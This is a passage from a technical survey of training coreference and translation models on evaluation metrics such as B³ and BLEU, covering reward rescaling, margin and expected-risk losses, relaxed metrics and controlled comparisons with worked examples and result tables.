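Here c runs over the options for mention i, and $t_i$ is the correct option that the model currently scores highest. If the mention has no antecedent, $t_i$ is the dummy option. Because $t_i$ depends on the model's scores, the loss is not convex, even for a linear model, so training can settle in a local minimum.

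The cost Δ is zero for a correct option and otherwise depends only on the type of error. Wiseman and colleagues set it to 1.2 for a false new error, 0.5 for a false anaphor and 1 for a wrong link. Clark and Manning used the same loss as their baseline, with costs of 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0, which they chose for English by grid search. In both cases Δ is at least twice as large for a false new error as for a false anaphor, probably because the data are imbalanced. Among the mentions that Wiseman and colleagues' system extracts, those without an antecedent outnumber the others by almost 3.5 to 1, so a model trained with equal costs would start new clusters too readily.

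For mention c, the false new error gives a loss of 0.8 × (1 + 1.0 − 0.6) = 1.12. The gradient lowers the score for "no antecedent" and raises the score for b equally, and it is zero for every other score. Wiseman and colleagues chose a margin loss over likelihood because computing updates for two scores per mention is faster than computing them for all.

Like REINFORCE, the method needs pretraining. Wiseman and colleagues first trained parts of their network on two easier tasks: deciding whether a mention has an antecedent, and choosing the antecedent of a mention known to have one. Clark and Manning also pretrained their model.

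A margin loss does not always beat likelihood on coreference. In *An Empirical Analysis of Optimization for Max-Margin NLP*, Kummerfeld, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein (2015) retrained existing systems for parsing, summarisation, named entity recognition and coreference with several losses. Margin methods matched or beat likelihood on nearly every task, but not on coreference. Kummerfeld et al. suggest that likelihood may deal better with several correct antecedents, and they note that the coreference system's error costs had been tuned for a likelihood loss. The second explanation is plausible, since hand-set costs do not carry over well from one loss to another.

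### Reward rescaling

Clark and Manning kept this loss and replaced the fixed costs with measured ones. They take the model's current top-scoring link for every mention, change one link at a time, and recompute B³. The cost of an option is the best score attainable by changing that one decision, minus the score with this option:

$$\Delta_r(c, i) = \max_{a'} R(a_1, \ldots, a', \ldots, a_T) - R(a_1, \ldots, c, \ldots, a_T)$$

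Here $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the top-scoring links, and a′ and c are both in position i. Greedy decoding would output these top-scoring links, so the costs refer to the clustering the model would produce at test time. Nothing is sampled, so there is no sampling noise.

In the example, b links to a, c starts a new cluster, and d links to c although it has no true antecedent. Suppose the model scores d's options as follows. The last column is each option's cost times its margin violation, which is 1 plus the option's score minus 0.7, the score of the correct option.

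| Option for d | Score | B³ F1 | Cost | Cost × violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to c | 1.0 | 0.706 | 0.094 | 0.122 |
| Link to a | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.160 |
| Link to b | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| No antecedent (correct) | 0.7 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

Linking d to a or b is worse than linking it to c because it adds a wrong mention to a larger cluster. The largest product belongs to a, so the update lowers a and raises "no antecedent", even though c is the current top choice. After a few such updates, c becomes the largest violation and is lowered instead. With the fixed cost of 0.4 for any false anaphor, the products would be 0.52 for c and 0.48 for a, so the first update would lower c. The fixed cost is the same for both errors, so their products differ only because of their scores.

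The costs also change during training. Once the model gets d right, the cost of starting a new cluster for c rises from 0.063 to 0.200, which roughly triples the weight of that mistake in the loss.

This matters when adding a correct link would lower F1. In the earlier example with gold clusters {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, linking c to b lowers F1 by 0.097 as long as d is wrongly attached to c. Reward rescaling gives "no antecedent" a penalty of zero there, and the loss for c has no gradient. The mistake at d has a penalty of 0.111, so training corrects d first. Once d is corrected, c's missing link has a penalty of 0.125, and training starts to correct that too. A fixed penalty would train the model to link c to b from the beginning.

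Costs measured one change at a time are accurate for single changes but can badly understate the effect of several changes together. In the four-mention example, the costs of the two mistakes, 0.063 and 0.094, add up to 0.157, but correcting both raises F1 by 0.294.

#### What the measured costs look like

Clark and Manning averaged the measured penalties for each type of error on the English test data and scaled them so that a wrong link had a penalty of 1.0. False new errors averaged 0.79 and false anaphors 0.38. The grid search had selected 0.8 and 0.4 without using these figures. The hand-tuned penalties were already about right on average, so any advantage of reward rescaling has to come from the variation within each type, which was large.

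The error counts are consistent with this. The model trained with reward rescaling made slightly more errors on the test set than the one with fixed costs (4,966 against 4,933), but it scored better because its errors were less damaging. A false new error on a proper noun has an average cost of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for other mentions, perhaps because names connect distant parts of a document. Reward rescaling cut these errors from 403 to 334, while false anaphors on proper nouns, which have a low cost, rose from 597 to 660. Pronouns in telephone conversations often belong to very large clusters, so a wrong link there has an average cost of 1.21, and these errors fell from 81 to 67.

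#### Requirements and running time

Like Clark and Manning's version of REINFORCE, the method depends on independent decisions and needs a B³ score for every option of every mention. A document with 1,000 mentions requires 500,500 scores.

However, many of these evaluations are redundant. With the other links fixed, attaching a mention to any member of the same earlier cluster gives the same clustering, so one evaluation per cluster is enough. Clark and Manning do not report training times, so it is unclear how much time the evaluations add, but they do replace the grid search over penalties.

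### Candidate sets for word sequences

A translation model cannot use reward rescaling directly, because each word affects the probabilities of the words after it, but it can apply a margin loss to whole sentences. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) adapted several such losses from older linear models. For each source sentence, the model generates a set of candidates, usually 16, by beam search. The error of a candidate u is 1 minus its sentence-level BLEU, and its score s(u) is the average of the model's word scores before the softmax.

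The loss uses the candidate with the highest BLEU, written u*, in place of the human reference. Edunov and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than using the reference itself. Adding the reference to the candidate set could destabilise training, because the model learned to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly more probable. This satisfies the loss, but the model then generates very poor sentences.

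The max-margin loss compares u* with the candidate û that has the highest model score:

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \Delta(\hat u) - \Delta(u^*) + s(\hat u) - s(u^*)\big)$$

Suppose u*, û and a third candidate have costs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The loss is the cost difference between û and u* plus their score difference, or 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Once u* has the top score, û and u* are the same sentence and the loss is zero, however close the runner-up is. This version therefore doesn't enforce the margin that the structured hinge would.

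The multi-margin loss restores it by summing the same expression over all candidates. In the example, the third candidate adds 0.1, for a total of 0.4, because it scores below u* by less than the difference in their costs.

The softmax-margin loss replaces the maximum with a smooth version:

$$L = -s(u^*) + \log \sum_{u} \exp\big(s(u) + \Delta(u)\big)$$

In the example this gives 1.84. The gradient raises the score of u*, lowers the scores of both other candidates, and never quite reaches zero. Le and Titov's hand-tuned coreference baseline works the same way, because multiplying an option's probability by e raised to its cost is the same as adding the cost to its score.

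The choice between the three makes little difference. On German-to-English translation they scored 32.55, 32.59 and 32.71 BLEU, each combined with an ordinary word-level loss. Training time depends more on when the candidates are generated. Using an expected-risk loss, Edunov and colleagues found that generating them all once in advance made training 26 times faster than generating new ones at every step, but lowered BLEU from 32.85 to 32.44. Candidates generated in advance become less useful because the model may learn to rank them correctly after a single update and then make new mistakes that are not in the set.

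#### Ranking the whole candidate list

Later work ranked the candidates against each other as well as against the best one. BRIO, a summarisation method that Yixin Liu and colleagues published in 2022, orders a set of generated summaries by ROUGE and applies a hinge to every pair:

$$L = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\ f(u_j) - f(u_i) + (j - i)\lambda\big)$$

Here $u_1$ is the best candidate, f is the log-probability adjusted for length, and λ is a constant. With 16 candidates there are 120 pairs, or 15 if each is compared only with the best. The required margin grows with the difference in rank, so two summaries next to each other in the ranking need the same separation whether their ROUGE scores are almost equal or far apart. SLiC, from a group at Google in the same year, also used a margin loss on pairs of candidates, ordered by their similarity to the reference. A 2023 version replaced that similarity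 with human preferences.

For large language models, a closely related method from 2023, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), has largely replaced these two methods. It also takes a preferred and a rejected answer and widens the gap between their log-probabilities, measured relative to a frozen reference model. It uses a smooth logistic loss instead of the hinge, so the gradient shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero. SimPO, a 2024 variant, dropped the reference model and brought back an explicit margin. Developers now often use such losses alongside policy gradients. For example, training for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, includes a DPO stage followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pairwise losses need only a judgement of which answer is better, so they suit preferences that nobody has expressed as a number.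 When a metric does give a number, they discard the size of the difference, which reward rescaling was designed to use.

### Beam search optimisation

Ranking complete candidates does not show where in a sentence the search went wrong. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, put the loss inside the search. Their model assigns scores to partial sentences without turning them into probabilities, and training penalises it whenever the correct beginning of the sentence drops off the beam, or comes close to doing so. For a beam of size K, it works like this:

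1. The model extends the partial sentences on the beam by one word and keeps the K with the highest scores.
2. Training compares the correct prefix with the lowest-ranked of the K. If the correct prefix does not lead by at least 1, this counts as a violation.
3. After a violation, the search throws away the beam and restarts from the correct prefix. Otherwise it carries on with the beam it has.
4. At the last word the requirement is stricter, and the full reference has to outscore the best wrong sentence by 1.

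Each violation adds a term of the form used in slack rescaling:

$$\Delta(\hat y^{(K)}_{1:t})\,\big(1 + f(\hat y^{(K)}_{1:t}) - f(y_{1:t})\big)$$

where $y_{1:t}$ is the correct prefix, $\hat y^{(K)}_{1:t}$ is the one in last place and f is the model's score. Wiseman and Rush illustrate the procedure with the target "a red dog runs quickly today" and a beam of three. The correct prefix falls off at the fourth word, so the search starts again from "a red dog runs" and the model gets practice at the rest of the sentence. Restarting also saves computation. Every wrong prefix branches off from the correct one, so a single backward pass through the network can collect the gradients for all the violations.

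Before the last word, the correct prefix only has to stay on the beam, even if several wrong prefixes score higher. Because it must score higher than the last-place prefix on the training beam, Wiseman and Rush recommend making that beam one larger than the test beam.

The model learned nothing from a random start, so they began with likelihood training. They then used a beam of two and enlarged it by one every two passes through the data. On the German-to-English data that Ranzato and colleagues had used, the method raised BLEU from 24.03 to 26.36 with a test beam of five. With a beam of six, it trained on 1,458 words per second, about a ninth of the 13,038 for likelihood training.

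Very little of the gain came from the metric. The cost Δ in these experiments was 1 minus the sentence-level BLEU of the wrong prefix. When Wiseman and Rush replaced it with a constant 1, BLEU on the development data fell only from 28.45 to 28.21. Most of the improvement seems to come from training the model to keep the correct sequence in its beam during search, which would help even without a metric in the loss.

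### Direct loss minimisation

All the losses so far are stand-ins for the metric. McAllester, Hazan and Keshet (2010), in *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction*, showed that under certain conditions the metric's expected value for the top-scoring output itself has a gradient. For a single input, the top-scoring output changes abruptly as the parameters change. But if the inputs vary continuously, as recorded sounds do, a small change in the parameters changes the output for only a small fraction of inputs, so the metric's average value changes smoothly.

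The gradient can be estimated by decoding twice. The first pass finds the usual output $y_w$. The second adds a small multiple ε of the cost to every score before choosing:

$$y_{\text{direct}} = \arg\max_{y'} \big[s(y') + \varepsilon\,\Delta(y')\big] \qquad \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(y_w)] = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla s(y_{\text{direct}}) - \nabla s(y_w)\big]$$

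McAllester and colleagues proved this for scores that are linear in the parameters, and *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization* (Song, Schwing and colleagues, 2015) extended it to neural networks. The structured hinge also uses an output with a high score and a high task loss, but compares it with the reference. Direct loss minimization compares it with the model's own output, so an input contributes only if a small nudge changes that output.

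Subtracting the cost instead of adding it gives the same gradient in the limit, with the sign reversed. For any usable ε the two versions behave differently, as mention d shows. With ε = 1, neither version changes d's top choice, so there is no update. With ε = 4, subtracting the costs puts "no antecedent" first, and the update raises its score and lowers c's. Adding the costs puts a first, and the update lowers a's score and raises c's, even though c is also wrong, with a lower cost than a.

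McAllester and colleagues got better results by moving towards better outputs. Song and colleagues found the reverse with deep networks, so the theorem gives little guidance on which to use. It is also hard to choose ε. If it is too small, almost no input produces an update, and if it is too large, the estimate is no longer close to the gradient. Karmon and Keshet (2018), in *Risk Minimization in Structured Prediction using Orbit Loss*, call the method extremely sensitive to ε.

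The first tests were on speech, where the task was to mark when each sound in a recording begins. After training on 1,796 recordings, McAllester and colleagues' system placed 86.0% of the boundaries within 10 milliseconds of the human annotation, compared with 80.0% for an earlier max-margin system. Karmon and Keshet repeated the comparison with only 150 training recordings, and most of the advantage disappeared. Direct loss minimisation placed 81.0% within 10 milliseconds and the structured hinge 79.4%, but the hinge did slightly better on the error measure that both were trained to reduce (0.45 against 0.47).

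The second decoding pass can be difficult when the task loss is not a sum over parts. Song and colleagues trained on average precision, which scores a ranked list by how near the top the relevant items are. There are too many orders to try them all, but the best solution always keeps the relevant items in order of score, and the irrelevant ones too. A step-by-step algorithm therefore only has to find how to interleave the two lists, which takes time proportional to the product of their lengths. Each new metric needs its own algorithm.

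A more basic obstacle for coreference and translation is that the proof requires continuous inputs, and text is discrete. McAllester and colleagues note that the update can still be used on text, but without the guarantee that it follows the gradient of the metric.

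## Replacing the metric with a smooth approximation

A relaxation makes the metric itself differentiable. If a probability replaces each yes-or-no cluster membership in the B³ formula, the formula becomes a smooth function of the model's scores, and ordinary gradient descent can maximise it. This avoids the sampling noise and baseline of policy gradients, and training does not have to recompute the metric for every alternative link, as it does with reward rescaling. The gradient also reflects how the links interact, because the score depends on all of them.

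The drawback is that this is the exact gradient of the smooth score rather than of the metric. How much that matters depends on how closely the smooth score tracks the metric value of the model's final clusters.

### From links to entities

B³ compares clusters, but a mention-ranking model gives only link probabilities. Le and Titov convert one into the other. Any mention might be the first of its entity, so a document with n mentions has n potential entities, where $E_u$ is the entity that begins with mention u. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the probability that mention i links to mention j, with $\ell_{ii}$ standing for "no antecedent", and let $q_{iu}$ be the probability that mention i belongs to $E_u$. Then

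$$q_{ii} = \ell_{ii}, \qquad q_{iu} = \sum_{j=u}^{i-1} \ell_{ij}\, q_{ju} \quad \text{for } u < i$$

with $q_{iu} = 0$ when u > i, because a mention cannot belong to an entity that begins after it.

A mention can join an earlier entity only by linking to a mention that already belongs to it, and the sum runs over all such links. The model processes mentions in order, so the probabilities on the right-hand side are always available.

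Suppose mention 2 links to mention 1 with probability 0.9, and mention 3 links to mention 1 with probability 0.3, to mention 2 with probability 0.3 and to nothing with probability 0.4. Mention 3 then belongs to entity 1 with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57.

| | Entity 1 | Entity 2 | Entity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mention 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mention 3 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
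| **Soft size** | 2.47 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Le and Titov prove that each mention's probabilities of belonging to the different entities sum to one, and that a later mention is never more likely to belong to an entity than the mention that begins it. For example, if mention 2 probably refers back to mention 1, then it probably doesn't begin a new entity 2, so mention 3 has a low probability of belonging to entity 2.

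For mention 3, the most probable single option is "no antecedent", at 0.40, so greedy decoding starts a new cluster. But its most probable entity is entity 1, because both of its possible links usually lead there.

Later coreference models used the same entity probabilities to build better representations of mentions, rather than as part of a loss. One example is *entity equalization*, a 2019 method that *Revealing the Myth of Higher-Order Inference in Coreference Resolution* (2020) describes.

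### Soft counts and temperature

The size of a soft cluster is the sum of its membership probabilities, as in the last row of the table. Its overlap with a gold cluster is the same sum, taken only over the mentions in that gold cluster. B³ can be computed from these two quantities alone.

If the three mentions really form one cluster, precision is 1 and recall is (2.47² + 0.13² + 0.40²)/9 = 0.698, so the soft F1 is 0.822. The greedy output, which leaves mention 3 on its own, scores 0.714. Moving 0.03 of mention 3's probability from "no antecedent" to the link with mention 1 raises the soft F1 to 0.831 but doesn't change the greedy output or its score.

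The soft score also differs from the expected reward, which is 0.860 here, because the relaxed formula squares the average overlap, which gives a smaller value than averaging the squared overlap.

Le and Titov also relax LEA, a metric based on the links inside each cluster. To get a soft link count, they multiply the membership probabilities of each pair of mentions and add up the products. For entity 1 this gives 0.9 + 0.57 + 0.9 × 0.57 = 1.98 links, compared with 3 for a full cluster of three. Multiplying treats the memberships as independent, but mention 3 may join entity 1 through mention 2. The true probability that mentions 2 and 3 both belong to entity 1 is 0.54, not 0.51.

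A temperature T controls how soft the memberships are:

$$q_{iu}(T) = \frac{q_{iu}^{1/T}}{\sum_v q_{iv}^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As T falls towards zero, each mention's most probable entity takes all the weight, and the soft score approaches the true metric. In the example it changes as follows:

| Temperature | Mention 3 in entity 1 | Soft B³ F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.822 |
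| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.887 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.991 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the soft score approaches 1.000, the true B³ score of a clustering that puts every mention in its most probable entity. But greedy best-link decoding still outputs the clustering that scores 0.714, so in this case lowering the temperature moves the soft score further from the score of the actual output.

A very low temperature also brings back the original problem. At T = 0.02, the same shift of 0.03 in probability changes the soft F1 by less than a ten-millionth. *Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning* (2026) notes that the usual compromise is annealing, which starts at a high temperature and lowers it during training. Le and Titov recommended annealing but left it for future work and kept T at 1, so their smooth score measures soft clusters that the model never outputs.

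### Results on coreference

Le and Titov's baseline, trained with hand-set costs, is a probabilistic version of Wiseman and colleagues' mention-ranking model. They trained further from this baseline with each of the other losses and tested on the English data of the 2012 shared task:

| Training loss | CoNLL score |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on links, hand-set costs (baseline) | 64.13 |
| Cross-entropy on entities, same costs | 64.25 |
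| Relaxed B³, β = 1 | 64.51 |
| Relaxed B³, β = √1.4 | 64.61 |
| Relaxed LEA, β = 1 | 64.39 |
| Relaxed LEA, β = √1.8 | 64.66 |

The largest gain is 0.53 points, of which 0.12 comes from changing from links to entities, without any metric in the loss. The LEA-trained model also slightly outscored the B³-trained one on B³ (62.04 against 61.99). Le and Titov attribute this to the two metrics behaving similarly in ordinary cases.

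Training took about 15 hours, compared with the 7 days that Le and Titov cite for reward rescaling from that project's code repository. The losses may not be the reason, because Clark and Manning's network is deeper and trains for 300 passes through the data, compared with 20 for Le and Titov's, which could explain the whole difference. Clark and Manning's model also started from a higher baseline, scoring 65.36 before any training on the metric, which is more than Le and Titov's best. Le and Titov's gain of 0.53 from a weaker baseline is therefore not clearly better than the 0.37 they quote for reward rescaling.

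#### Why the best objective was not F1

The β in the table comes from a general form of F1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

In Fβ, recall has β² times the weight of precision. Le and Titov tried eight values of β between √0.8 and 2 on the development data, and the best were √1.4 for B³ and √1.8 for LEA. These give recall 1.4 and 1.8 times the weight of precision, even though the test used F1, which should have made β = 1 the best training objective.

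The extra weight on recall corrects the model's tendency to miss links when β = 1. On the development data, the relaxed B³ loss with β = 1 cut false anaphors from 2,395 to 1,987 and wrong links from 1,207 to 1,125, but false new errors rose from 1,542 to 1,841. The model had become less likely to link mentions, probably because the relaxed loss lacks the baseline's heavy penalty for false new errors. In one document, the baseline wrongly linked the "it" of "it's just a matter of time" to "the virus". The model trained with β = 1 avoided this mistake, but in another document it failed to link "We" to "our". With β = √1.4, the model got both right.

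Le and Titov offer two hypotheses. The training and development documents may differ statistically, so that the best β for one is not the best for the other. Alternatively, the relaxed score at T = 1 may be too far from the real F1 for the two to have the same optimum. Annealing would test the second hypothesis.

The decoder may also help explain why the best β differs from 1. In the example above, best-link decoding leaves mention 3 on its own, even though the soft score places it mostly in entity 1. Giving recall more weight raises the link probabilities, which could compensate for this. If so, annealing alone would not bring the best β back to 1, because even at low temperatures the score is computed over entities rather than links.

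The relaxation replaced the three hand-set costs with one number that still had to be tuned. For LEA, tuning that number accounts for about half the gain.

### Relaxed decoders and the effect of annealing

*A Continuous Relaxation of Beam Search for End-to-end Training* (Goyal, Neubig and colleagues, 2017) relaxes both the decoder and the loss in sequence labelling, a close counterpart to the experiment that Le and Titov did not run. Ordinary beam search keeps one partial output in each beam position. The relaxed version keeps a weighted combination of all the candidates, with the most weight on those whose scores are closest to the score that ordinary search would select for that position. The loss is then a weighted count of wrong labels, and gradients pass through the whole search.

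They tested it on supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,284 detailed grammatical categories. With a beam of three, likelihood training reached 82.42% accuracy. The relaxed loss reached 82.65% at a constant high temperature and 85.82% with annealing, so nearly all of the gain depended on annealing. A constant, very low temperature made training unstable. These results make it more plausible that Le and Titov's fixed temperature held back their results, although supertagging has a much simpler metric. The method's loss must be a sum over steps, which rules out BLEU and B³.

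Relaxed decoding is also used with large language models. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable words, up to a total probability of p. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) replaces this hard cutoff with a smooth one, so that a model can learn its own values of p and the temperature.

Methods other than annealing can also ease the temperature trade-off. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) studies this trade-off for average precision, which depends on yes-or-no comparisons between pairs of scores. The relaxation replaces each comparison with an S-shaped curve that becomes steeper as the temperature falls. In a test on a single batch of 1,000 images, a temperature of 0.1 gave plentiful gradients but a poor approximation. At 0.0001, when each image's list of matches was ranked separately, most correct matches received no gradient and training stalled.

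Ranking all the pairs of images in one list solved this. Each correct match then entered about a million comparisons instead of a thousand, and more than 150 of those comparisons still had a useful gradient even at 0.0001. At the same precision, the resulting models retrieved up to four times as many correct pairs as models trained with the best earlier relaxation of average precision.

### Relaxed metrics for text

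In BLEU, a word counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. *Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score* (Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov, 2017) replaces the metric's word counts with probabilities. Suppose "dog" occurs once in the reference, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 at one position and 0.5 at another. The two positions contribute 0.8/(1 + 0.5) and 0.5/(1 + 0.8), for a total of 0.81. The true expected count is 0.90, the probability that "dog" appears at least once. The formula always gives a lower bound when no word occurs more than once in the reference, but real sentences often repeat words.

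On a small German-to-English dataset, greedy decoding scored 26.60 BLEU after likelihood training, 27.16 after REINFORCE and 27.83 after training on the bound. With a beam of five, the bound's advantage over likelihood training shrank from 1.23 points to 0.54. On a much larger dataset, training on the bound gained 1.53 points with greedy decoding but lost 0.20 with beam search, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The bound also applies only to the words that BLEU evaluates, and the earlier output words that the model takes as input are still discrete choices.

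Some newer metrics are neural networks, which makes them easier to relax. BARTScore measures how probable the reference text is under a language model, given the output. *DTO* (Girard and Piccardi, 2026) trained a model to rewrite story endings by passing BARTScore "soft tokens", which are averages of word vectors weighted by the model's probabilities. Compared with likelihood training, this raised ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, from 60.9 to 61.5 and BLEU from 34.5 to 35.5, though neither metric was in the loss. On a second dataset, BARTScore and BLEU improved but ROUGE-L fell from 24.8 to 23.1. As with soft clusters, the metric scores a blend that the model never outputs.

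Relaxing each metric by hand takes work, and *Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics* points out that complex metrics may have no stable closed formula.

### Adding noise to a solver

A more general method leaves the discrete algorithm unchanged and adds random noise to its input scores. Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, run the solver several times with different noise and average the solutions. The average changes smoothly with the scores even though each solution jumps. If the solver only picks the highest score and the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the exact average is the softmax. The same method works for sorting or finding shortest paths, with the amount of noise acting as the temperature. However, it brings back sampling, which relaxing a formula avoids. *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs*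 (2026) applies the method to scheduling repairs to power networks.

*Differentiable Clustering with Perturbed Spanning Forests* (Stewart, Bach and colleagues, 2023) applied it to clustering. The solver joins the most similar items first, skips any pair already connected, and stops when a chosen number of clusters remains. On images from ten classes, training with 1,000 labels and no examples from six of the classes gave a lower clustering error than training an ordinary classifier with 10,000 labels from all ten. Coreference would be harder because the number of clusters is not known in advance. The loss compares the solver's result with a solution that respects the known clusters, so it does not train on a metric such as B³.

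## Which loss scores higher in controlled comparisons

Gains from different papers are hard to compare because each paper starts from its own network and baseline. For example, Le and Titov's relaxed losses gained more than reward rescaling did, but from a weaker baseline. Two experiments avoid this problem by training the same network separately with each of several losses. On coreference, the max-margin loss with measured costs scored highest, and REINFORCE barely beat the hand-tuned loss. On translation, expected risk (the loss used in minimum risk training) scored highest, and the plain max-margin loss scored lowest of the losses that used the metric. These gaps are small, about 0.3 points in both experiments.

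### Three losses on one coreference model

Clark and Manning compared fixed costs, REINFORCE and reward rescaling on the English and Chinese data of the 2012 shared task. The last two used B³ as the reward. An older rule-based system from Stanford supplied the mentions, so the models differed only in how they linked mentions.

| Language | Training loss | MUC | B³ | CEAFe | CoNLL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
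| English | Max-margin, fixed costs | 74.65 | 63.03 | 58.40 | 65.36 |
| English | REINFORCE | 74.48 | 63.09 | 58.67 | 65.41 |
| English | Max-margin, reward rescaling | 74.56 | 63.40 | 59.23 | 65.73 |
| Chinese | Max-margin, fixed costs | 69.24 | 61.26 | 60.14 | 63.54 |
| Chinese | REINFORCE | 69.44 | 61.48 | 59.98 | 63.64 |
| Chinese | Max-margin, reward rescaling | 69.40 | 61.76 | 60.47 | 63.88 |

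Clark and Manning call the advantage of reward rescaling significant, but they name no statistical test and don't report how much scores vary between training runs with different random initializations. REINFORCE's leads of 0.05 and 0.10 over fixed costs could easily be chance. Reward rescaling's leads of 0.37 and 0.34 are more believable, partly because they are similar in the two languages. The three losses finishing in the same order in both languages is weak evidence, because a random order would repeat one time in six.

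If anything, the comparison favored fixed penalties, because Clark and Manning had tuned them separately for each language. Reward rescaling scored higher without that tuning.

Three quarters of the English gain in the CoNLL score came from CEAFe, which Clark and Manning left out of the reward. Compared with fixed costs, reward rescaling raised CEAFe by 0.83 points and B³, the metric used in training, by 0.37, while MUC fell by 0.09. The gain in CEAFe makes it less likely that the model merely learned to exploit some quirk of B³. In Chinese, B³ gained the most, at 0.50 points.

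REINFORCE made the model less likely to link mentions. In Chinese, it raised B³ precision from 64.71 with fixed costs to 67.52 but lowered recall from 58.16 to 56.43. The English scores changed in the same directions, but by less. Reward rescaling nearly matched REINFORCE's precision in Chinese (67.48), with half a point more recall. In English, it improved on fixed costs in both precision and recall.

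Clark and Manning attribute REINFORCE's small gain to a mismatch between training and testing. REINFORCE improves the average score over sampled links, but at test time the model always takes the most probable link. REINFORCE also raises the probability of every correct antecedent, although the model needs only one. They believe this mismatch offsets the benefit of training on the metric.

That explanation is a conjecture because the experiment didn't isolate it. REINFORCE and reward rescaling differ in how they set the other links, how many scores they adjust and whether they stop at a margin. Any of these differences could explain the gap of 0.32 points in English and 0.24 in Chinese.

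Clark and Manning's experiment also lacks a model trained by likelihood, although Kummerfeld and colleagues had found that likelihood outperformed margin losses on coreference. The results show that measured costs work better than fixed ones within a margin loss, but not that a margin loss is the best choice for coreference.

### Which errors reward rescaling avoids

Reward rescaling scored higher despite making slightly more errors. On the English test set, the counts by type hardly differ:

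| Error | Fixed costs | Reward rescaling | Average measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False new | 1,719 | 1,725 | 0.79 |
| False anaphor | 1,956 | 1,994 | 0.38 |
| Wrong link | 1,258 | 1,247 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the count of each error type by its average cost gives totals of 3,359 for fixed costs and 3,367 for reward rescaling. By this measure, reward rescaling should have scored slightly lower. Costs vary widely within each type, so its better score must come from making less costly errors of the same types.

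For proper nouns, the number of errors rose slightly, from 1,221 to 1,227, but their combined penalty, calculated from the average penalty for each error type on proper nouns, fell by about 3%. This was because there were fewer false new errors and more false anaphors, which carry a smaller penalty. For pronouns in telephone conversations, the number of errors fell from 248 to 235 and their combined penalty fell by about 6%.

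Clark and Manning chose these two groups because reward rescaling helped them particularly, so the groups are not typical. The model made 69 fewer false new errors on proper nouns but 75 more on all other mentions. At average costs of 0.90 and 0.77 per error, the first change lowers the total cost by about 62 and the second raises it by about 58, so there is almost no net benefit. Most of the improvement probably depends on factors that a breakdown by mention type misses. Clark and Manning point to cluster size, the errors already in the clusters and the value of the other available links.

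### Seven losses on one translation model

Edunov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. They first trained a convolutional network, which processes words in short overlapping windows, with a word-level loss. They then continued training it with each of five losses that score whole sentences, usually using 16 candidate translations from beam search. Unlike Clark and Manning, they repeated every run five times with different random starting points and reported the variation.

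The stronger baseline uses label smoothing. In ordinary likelihood training, the target distribution gives all of the probability to the reference word. Label smoothing moves a little of that probability to the rest of the vocabulary, which discourages overconfidence.

| Loss | How it uses BLEU | Test BLEU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Not at all | 31.78 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | Not at all | 32.23 | 0.10 |
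| Max-margin | Picks the target and sets the margin | 32.55 | 0.09 |
| Multi-margin | Picks the target and sets the margins | 32.59 | 0.07 |
| Sequence likelihood | Picks the target | 32.68 | 0.09 |
| Softmax-margin | Picks the target and adds costs to scores | 32.71 | 0.07 |
| Expected risk | Weights every candidate by its cost | 32.84 | 0.08 |

The last five losses are mixed with the smoothed word-level loss. With five runs per loss, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 0.05. Expected risk scores 0.29 higher than max-margin, which is more than five standard errors, and 0.13 higher than softmax-margin, which is between two and three. Random variation between training runs is therefore unlikely to explain the lead over max-margin and fairly unlikely to explain the lead over softmax-margin. The runs all use one dataset, so they can't show whether the order would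 hold for another language pair.

Sequence likelihood raises the probability of the candidate with the highest BLEU relative to the other 15, and ignores how much worse those others are. It still gains 0.45 points over label smoothing, compared with 0.61 for expected risk. Softmax-margin also uses the size of each cost, but it scores only 0.03 higher than sequence likelihood, which is well within the noise. In translation, most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the best candidate. On coreference, by contrast, reward rescaling differed from its baseline only in the size of the costs.

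#### Candidates, mixing and starting point

When Edunov and colleagues trained with expected risk, candidates from beam search gave better validation scores than sampled ones at every set size they tried. Sampled candidates are more varied, but this didn't make up for their lower probability.

Mixing in the word-level loss also helped. These tests used five candidates per sentence:

| Training | Test BLEU |
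|---|---|
| Smoothed likelihood only | 32.21 |
| Expected risk only | 32.45 |
| One of the two losses at random for each sentence | 32.61 |
| Expected risk only where word-level likelihood is no worse than the baseline's | 32.79 |
| Weighted sum, with 0.3 on smoothed likelihood | 32.85 |

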